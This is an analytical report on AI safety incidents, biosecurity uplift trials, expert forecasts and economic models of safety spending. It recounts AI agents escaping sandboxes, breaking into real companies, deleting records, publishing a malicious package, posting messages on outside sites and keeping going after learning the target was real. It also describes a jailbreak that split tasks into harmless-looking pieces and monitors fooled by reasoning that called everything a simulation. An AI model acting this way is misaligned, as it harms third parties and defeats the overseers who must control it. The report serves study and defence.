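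OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company improved that version with hindsight, so the estimate is probably too optimistic. Staff also let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, so they might have dismissed another one.

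### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found. In each incident, the company had asked a model to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left the connection open.

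Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Within an hour, 15 outside systems had installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

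In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task when it couldn't reach its target, but the test gave it no way to stop, and it went on to break into outside systems. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The company at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, but later withdrew that judgement. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the attacks possible, but a better-behaved model would have done less damage.

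### The attack that began with a user

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is the only one of these incidents in which a person deliberately used a model to attack others. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

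The group's operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm doing authorised tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A stricter filter might have blocked some of these tasks, but it would also have blocked real security firms, which ask the same questions. Refusals failed to prevent the attack, but Anthropic's monitoring detected suspicious activity, and the company ended the attack by closing the group's accounts over the following ten days.

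### Which defence failed

Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on more than ten outside websites, which they call closer to spam than to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the sites was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI's agents also went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one instance they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a hacking test that gave it internet access by design. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

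The table sorts the ten incidents by the defence that failed first. Several belong in more than one row because better monitoring could have ended most of them sooner.

| Defence that failed first | Incidents | Could a refusal filter have stopped them? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | The espionage campaign | Perhaps, if it had seen through the cover story |
| Test configuration | Anthropic's four test incidents | Probably, but it would have stopped the tests too |
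| Containment | Hugging Face | Yes, but it would have stopped the test too |
| Containment | OpenAI agents' messages on outside websites; the September internet access | Probably not |
| Monitoring | Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | Probably, but it would have stopped the test too |
| Monitoring | OpenAI agents on government websites | Unclear |

A better refusal filter is the natural remedy in one of the ten cases. Anthropic's four test incidents share a cause, and counting them as one makes it one in seven.

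Six of the other nine incidents happened in hacking tests that deliberately ran without filters. Anthropic checked three of them against the hacking classifiers it uses for customers, which would have stopped all three almost immediately because they flagged the instructions for the exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the steps in each run, and a single flag is enough to end a session. OpenAI says its filters would have flagged the Hugging Face agents too.

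Filters could in principle have stopped about seven of the ten incidents. But six of those were tests that a company or institute ran to find out how dangerous a model is without its filters, so the filters had to be off. Stricter filters would not have helped in these cases, because the existing ones already caught the behaviour wherever Anthropic and OpenAI checked.

The remaining three incidents involved OpenAI agents that communicated or gained access without permission. A filter for harmful requests would have found few to refuse. It might have caught an alleged attempt to hack an Education Department website. The evaluation group Transluce says agents that appeared to be OpenAI's made the attempt, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

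### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Monitors must now read the reasoning of every agent that uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests, if its model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says the changes came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

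These measures did not prevent the September escape, after which OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company acknowledged that the agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws and services OpenAI had misconfigured. The agents found no easy route that would also have hidden them from the monitors.

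Later in October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence in these tests, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts and ends the task. Outside testers who use models with weaker safeguards must now agree to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor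 the run live. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't succeed by permitted means may try others.

Anthropic's largest staffing change came before these disclosures. In early April 2026 it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers moved from training to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met their targets and could return to their usual work. Using public profiles, Glass.ai counted only 119 people working full time on safety at the company.

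The April effort was a large and costly shift towards safety, but it overlooked the tests in which Claude was breaking into real companies. Anthropic writes that it missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". Its staff had assumed that a test full of fictional companies was low-risk, and more money alone would not have corrected that assumption.

### Whether the missing precautions were cheap

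Some defences were clearly neglected. Anthropic had found the first three incidents by the day after it began searching, but the earliest of them dated from April. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a letter that this incident went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic looked only after OpenAI had disclosed its own failure. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic also thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope.

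OpenAI likewise failed to use tools it already had. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software that customers get cut attacks on outside systems by a factor of more than 100. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". He has reason to be angry, since his company was the victim, but OpenAI now requires this kind of monitoring, which suggests it agrees with him.

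Another cheap measure would have been to let agents give up and reward them for reporting that they were stuck, as OpenAI now plans to do in training. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By that count, an agent's task was about 47 times as likely to come up there if no model had solved it. OpenAI couldn't simply delete these tasks, because a test needs some that are too hard for current models.

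Anthropic had tried something similar and dropped it. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure, and another version without them. Staff suspected the training made the model lazy and found the second version more usable, so the company released that one, giving up a safeguard for a little convenience. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the training was a mistake.

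A company's safeguards may also cover only some of its systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic estimates from its own tests that its later classifiers add less than 1% to the computing cost of running a model, so extending them to every channel should cost far less than making them even harder to break.

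Other precautions would have been expensive. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July break-in, but agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Finding such flaws takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, and the September escape showed that the first repairs were incomplete. Companies also cannot easily make a model behave well when its containment fails. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33%.

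Monitoring has difficulties too. Anthropic's system for reviewing transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation and the monitor treated that as true. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. But the same change made it miss the research model's attack, which it had caught from the written reasoning.

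Modest effort therefore still seems enough to find serious gaps in containment and monitoring. Each search of OpenAI's defences between July and October found new ways round them. In Anthropic's latest rounds of classifier hardening, by contrast, testers got past the classifiers so rarely that they could barely distinguish one version from the next.

The staff who dismissed the June alert saw it among many others, and mistakes are easier to see in hindsight. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer reading, and the search found only four incidents. Stopping a test at every suspicious sign would have halted research. But by 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. Investigating that before letting the test continue would probably have taken hours or days, far less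 than the two-week pause that followed the break-in.

### What the list leaves out

The table includes only failures, so it would look the same if Anthropic's filters had turned away a hundred capable attackers in the same period. Successful misuse is also harder to find than test incidents, because people who misuse a model try to hide it, while a company can search its own test records. Both effects make refusals look less important than they are. The six hacking tests show what capable models may do without filters, which is a reason to keep the filters customers already have, whether or not they should be tightened.

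Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI kept its agents' use of outside websites quiet for months, according to Reuters, and asked the METR and Redwood investigators to focus on 7 to 13 July, although the warnings began in May. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the ten incidents here are a small part of the total. The rest all involve OpenAI's own agents, so including them would probably lower the share of incidents that refusal filters could have prevented.

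Most of the cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not because other companies' agents are safer. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants those companies to log such cases systematically and allow independent investigations of the worst.

None of the ten incidents was a catastrophe. Hugging Face lost some private code and limited internal data, and in the most serious of Anthropic's incidents a model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Small failures can reveal weaknesses that would matter more with a more capable model, and OpenAI calls the July break-in a "warning shot". But the expected loss from a rare disaster depends mostly on events that haven't happened. All ten incidents involved computers rather than biology, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the strictest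 biology filters are worth their drawbacks.

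## Trials and expert forecasts of how much risk safeguards remove

To study biological misuse without waiting for an incident, researchers run trials that compare people who have AI help with people who don't, and they ask experts to estimate the chance of an epidemic.

A filter can remove only the risk that the model adds. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.3% without AI and 1.3% with an unfiltered model. A perfect filter would then remove at most one percentage point. A filter that stops 80% of the dangerous users would remove 0.4 points if half of those users got equally good help from another model.

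### What AI added in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, both groups worked in four-hour sessions, without an instructor, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus.

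The researchers decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few novices succeeded to show whether AI helped or hindered them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

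The researchers then pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler ones. In this analysis, a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Still, mid-2025 models most likely helped novices a little. On the central estimate, a perfect filter on those models would have removed about 30% of a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task.

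The trial may understate what AI can do for a real attacker. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and AI might help with all of that. One of the trial's co-authors adds in a post for METR (2026) that many people are slow to learn how to use AI well. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have examined one. But the participants who used AI most did no better at growing cells, so more practice may not have helped much.

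### Why newer models may help more

Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of biology problems as novices with only the internet. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, below the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Leading human experts averaged 22%.

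One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that biology depends on manual skill that no chatbot can teach. This is consistent with participants in both groups rating YouTube the most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a second explanation in the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, a step that needs no manual skill.

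Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among those they requested. Many also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method on their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models often gave bad advice.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly were likely more able. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect, though nobody seems to have published one.

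Developers' own tests of newer models are a poor substitute. Reflection AI ran a small trial before releasing its open-weight model, Beam, in which novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Some used Beam and others used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Reflection AI concluded that neither model helps novices materially, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can suggest whether Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3 but can't show that both are harmless.

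If every developer compares a new model only with the best one already available, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass.

In Anthropic's planning exercise for its Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although no plan was judged fully workable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that trained people might gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Trained people are also closer to being able to cause harm, but no published laboratory trial seems to have tested them.

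The missing trials would be cheap. The one in Cambridge cost $1.9 million, about half a percent of the $360 million that Anthropic may have spent on safety computing in six months. According to METR, the harder problem is finding people who can run such a study, which took four people more than a year. Companies released four new leading models during the trial, so its results were out of date before publication. METR proposes a trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests are still a good guide.

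The post also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The current biology classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and early use gives a company time to reduce wrongful refusals. Anthropic's later, more precise biology filter for Fable supports this. The argument justifies having a classifier ready, but not setting it to block everything remotely suspicious while the measured uplift is small.

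### What forecasters think safeguards remove

Nobody can run a trial on epidemics, so the only direct estimates of how much risk safeguards remove are people's judgements. The largest set comes from a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, summarised in its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised it for various hypothetical situations.

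A second survey, linked to the Cambridge trial, covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues defined the disaster a little more broadly, as an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The table gives the median answers.

| Survey | Situation | Chance in 2028 |
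|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | No further assumptions | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | Before learning the trial's result | 0.3% |
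| Parry and colleagues | After learning it | 0.2% |
| Parry and colleagues | A new trial finds that 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

Experts in the first survey thought that AI able to help half of non-experts would add 0.95 points to the yearly risk, and that safeguards would remove 0.85 of those points, or about 90%. That figure is for a package of safeguards, so a company can't claim it for its filter alone. Developers would have to protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the model files private, and companies that sell made-to-order DNA would have to screen customers and orders. The summary doesn't give a separate figure for each measure with AI at that level.

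The figure also compares having safeguards with having none, so it doesn't measure how much another round of hardening would add, which is what the over-polishing complaint is about. A respondent could think that safeguards remove 90% of the added risk and that most of that benefit comes from the first simple version.

In the second survey, a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Learning the trial's result and seeing each other's forecasts narrowed the range. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

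Virologists' forecasts of the trial were the furthest from the result. The median virologist expected 30% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, while the median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. Their estimates of how easily a novice could make a virus therefore deserve some caution. Virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for beginners.

Respondents to the first survey underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Most didn't expect it to match a top team on the virology test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The second group, by contrast, overestimated how much AI would help people in the lab. The median forecaster now expects only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right about the newer models, those forecasts may be too low.

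Experts in the first survey said that AI matching a top virology team would raise the risk to 1.5%. AI then reached that level, but the median in the second survey in the table was still 0.3%. This may be because different people answered a slightly different question. People may also find a hypothetical test result more alarming than the same result once it arrives, in which case forecasts for hypothetical situations overstate both the risk and how much of it safeguards can remove.

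*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, bases its estimate on a risk model instead. It puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15% without AI help and perhaps 1.0% with it, while a shorter summary gives 0.1% and 0.6%. Both pairs imply that AI help makes such an epidemic about six or seven times as likely, somewhat more than the experts' median. The estimate is weaker confirmation of the experts' forecast than it seems, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the project.

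### What a delay of a few months is worth

In their package, the experts assumed that leading models stay private, but open-weight models are already close behind. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public measurement of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 (the open-weight model Hugging Face turned to in the July break-in) did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

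AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. Anyone with a model's files can also remove the training that makes it refuse. Open-weight models can be much cheaper. One attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The gap may have widened since. In April 2026, AISI saw a jump in hacking ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon match it. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model yet but remained far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block requests to develop exploits.

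Filters on closed models therefore mostly delay attackers' access to a given ability. Suppose open-weight models always trail closed ones by the same number of months and the filters work perfectly. Attackers then have the abilities that the best models had that many months ago, so the filters lower the risk by the amount it would have grown in that time. If the risk isn't growing, open-weight models help attackers just as much as closed ones would, and the filters don't reduce the risk.

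The table applies this to the experts' figures, on the assumption that the yearly risk would climb steadily from 0.3% to 1.25% as unfiltered models improve. It shows how many percentage points of risk the delay removes during that climb.

| Time for the risk to climb | 4-month gap | 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Two years | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Four years | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Even the largest of these is well below the 0.85 points that the experts credited to the whole package, and a four-year climb leaves less than a fifth of those points. The gaps come from hacking tests and may not hold for biology, although SecureBio's estimate of about four months is similar. Attackers also need only a model that is good enough, so once an open-weight model can do everything a particular attack requires, stricter filters on other models do nothing to prevent that attack.

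The calculation also assumes that every closed model has strong safeguards. If one leading company's model is as easy to jailbreak as Grok was in FAR.AI's test, attackers don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

A delay is more valuable if defenders use it. In hacking, a few months may be enough for defenders to find and fix many of the flaws that the next generation of open-weight models will be able to exploit, if they have access to the best closed models in the meantime. A filter that also blocks defenders wastes part of the delay, which is a stronger reason for vetted access than the inconvenience to researchers. In biology, a few months is very little time to develop a vaccine or pass a law on DNA orders, though defenders can prepare for an ability they have already seen in a closed model.

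A company that keeps its model private can also tighten the filter later. METR's post argues that a slightly higher risk for a few months may be tolerable for such a model if misuse is unlikely, because a new trial could prompt the company to act. The case for caution is strongest before an open-weight release, because nobody can tighten the filter on a model whose files are already on thousands of computers. Open-weight developers have so far published much less about their biology testing than Anthropic or OpenAI.

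### Where expert panels find the weakest work

Expert panels have assessed all of AI safety, including work unrelated to misuse. The best-known ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition appeared in July. Seven reviewers read public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, then graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

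The table shows the grades of the top three companies and the average for all nine, converted from letters to numbers on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | 1.0 |
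| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | 0.4 |

Existential safety, which concerns catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, is the weakest area. Six of the nine companies got an F for it. The reviewers considered each company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own systems, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. They called existing efforts "entirely inadequate" and questioned the industry's reliance on watching what models do, because "detection is not prevention".

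The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, more than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its reviewers had found the area that includes internal monitoring weak before most of the incidents came to light. Its advice to OpenAI included assessing the risks of using a model inside the company before staff use it widely.

Low marks for existential safety are unsurprising given the choice of reviewers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal are among the best-known academics who warn about extreme risks from AI, and Krueger initiated a public statement on the subject. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison research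 how to make AI reliable and responsible. None of them is listed as an economist or a biosecurity specialist.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on these issues. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company can lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven graders agreed. *Expert Survey* is a useful check because its specialists rated kinds of research rather than companies, and they too put early warning and monitoring near the top.

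Companies may do badly on existential safety partly because nobody yet knows how to control an AI system much more capable than its makers. Additional funding for that problem might achieve very little or produce the first real progress.

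## Economic models of how much to spend

Economists estimate how much to spend on prevention by comparing its cost with the losses it avoids, and several have done this for AI since 2025. Low grades for existential safety are not enough to determine how much money the work should get.

### A rule with one unknown

As in Shavell's model of liability, society wants *x* + *p*(*x*)·*L* to be as small as possible, where *x* is now spending on safety, *p*(*x*) the chance of a disaster and *L* the loss. Another dollar is worth spending if it lowers the expected loss, *p*(*x*)·*L*, by more than a dollar, so at the best level the last dollar lowers it by exactly one dollar. In symbols, −*p*′(*x*)·*L* = 1. Multiplying both sides by *x* and rearranging gives:

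*x* = *e* · *p*(*x*) · *L*

Here *e* is the elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If *e* is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss that remains after spending it. If an existing budget *x* is smaller than *e* · *p*(*x*) · *L*, more spending would pay for itself.

Take a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, the baseline that Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses. Spread evenly, that is 0.1% a year. At $10 million per life, the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $3.4 trillion a year. The best budget then depends entirely on *e*:

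| *e* | Fall in the risk from 10% more spending | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of its size | $340 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | $34 billion |
| 0.002 | 0.02% | $7 billion |
| 0.001 | 0.01% | $3.4 billion |

The leading companies' current spending, about $7 billion a year by a generous estimate, would be right if *e* were 0.002 and nearly fifty times too low if *e* were 0.1.

Nobody has measured *e*, because that would require knowing the chance of a catastrophe before and after a rise in spending, and nobody knows either figure. Stress tests show how much harder a filter has become to break, and experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute guessed how much epidemic risk a package of safeguards would remove, but neither gives the fall in catastrophic risk per dollar. *e* also differs between kinds of safety work and changes as spending grows, so even a good measurement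 today would not hold at ten times the budget.

### A ceiling on sensible spending

In their 2002 article, *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found an upper limit on spending that doesn't require knowing *e*. They concluded that the best amount for a firm to spend on protecting its data never exceeds about 37% of the loss it would expect without any protection.

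In the simplest case, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Let *k* be the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar prevents. The best budget, as a share of the original expected loss, is the natural logarithm of *k* divided by *k*. The 37% is the largest value this share can take, 1/e.

| Loss prevented by the first dollar (*k*) | Best budget as a share of expected loss |
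|---|---|
| $1 or less | 0% |
| $2 | 35% |
| $2.72 | 37% |
| $10 | 23% |
| $100 | 5% |

If protection hardly works, spending on it is a waste. If it works extremely well, a small budget removes nearly all the risk. The share worth spending peaks in between, at 1/e, or about 37%.

The limit holds only under certain assumptions. Gordon and Loeb considered a firm that cares only about its average loss, makes one decision, and faces smoothly diminishing returns from the first dollar. They proved the limit for two families of risk curves and left open whether it holds in general. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a curve that satisfied their conditions and justified spending 50%, and under slightly looser conditions he got arbitrarily close to 100%. That could happen if a safeguard did nothing until it was complete, such as a sandbox that is useless while one hole remains. Gordon and Loeb also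 left catastrophic losses out of their model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the model to controls on what AI agents do, which is closer to the model's original purpose than human extinction is.

### Sixteen percent of GDP, or nothing

Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease killed about 0.3% of those it threatened, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 by limiting economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. Using an earlier model, he and two colleagues found that Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a disease with a death rate of 0.44%.

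He grants that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. Another weakness is that nobody can point to a way of spending 4% of GDP on AI safety that is as dependable as staying at home was in 2020. People knew then that staying at home would lower their chance of infection, so *e* was clearly above zero.

Jones then builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and safety until the danger arrives, ten years from now. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values only people alive today. His calculation gives these shares of GDP, to be spent every year until the danger arrives:

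| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, instead of half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

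These shares seem too large for the model's own assumptions. By Jones's figures, removing the whole 1% risk would be worth about 1.2 years of GDP. Spending 15.8% for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP and removes only a third of the risk. The equation appears to count the results of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The paper is labelled version 0.5, but Gilson reported the same 8% average in January 2026.

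If that reading is right, the baseline answer drops to zero, because even the first dollars would each prevent only about 42 cents of expected loss. Every other row of the table also drops to zero, except the one that counts a future generation, which gives about 5%. Jones's 15.8% then becomes the answer for a 10% risk, and his 8.3% the answer for a 5% risk. Both risks are in line with the survey he cites, in which the median AI researcher gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But Jones's best-known claim is that a 1% risk justifies spending at least 1% of GDP. In his model, with all ten years of cost included, that would hold only if spending a year's GDP removed about seven eighths of the removable risk.

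The estimate of zero is no more trustworthy than the estimate of 15.8%. A year of American GDP is about $31 trillion, so the baseline implies that the first billion dollars lowers the removable risk by roughly 0.002%. The first billion might do far more if it paid for monitoring agents that no one yet watches. Jones does not claim to know how well the money would work, and his simulations let the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate range from 0 to 99%.

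His shorter calculation holds up better. He suggests, with a question mark, that *e* is plausibly at least 0.01. Multiplying it by a 1% risk and the value of a life gives 1.8% of a year's consumption. Spread over ten years, that is about $100 per American per year, or $34 billion a year in total. This is a ninth of the $310 billion he recommends but about five times present spending.

### What people would pay and what money would buy

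Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. In their baseline, AI that automates all work raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The planner would accept this AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%.

The 0.28% limit depends most on risk aversion, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value slowly enough, the planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction. With somewhat higher risk aversion than the baseline, the limit falls to about 0.001%, because once people are rich, more consumption adds too little to their lives to justify much risk of extinction. Varying the discount rate from 0.2% to 5% a year changes the limit much less, keeping it between 0.08% and 0.28%.

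The 0.28% limit applies to the decision whether to build the technology at all. Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop the technology. People would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They would still give up at least 10% to eliminate a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of delayed extinction. Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal" because actual spending on safety is close to zero as a share of GDP.

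The 87.5% sounds absurd partly because the people paying it live in an economy that grows by 30% a year, where they would regain their original standard of living in about seven years. It doesn't mean that people today should give up that much of their income.

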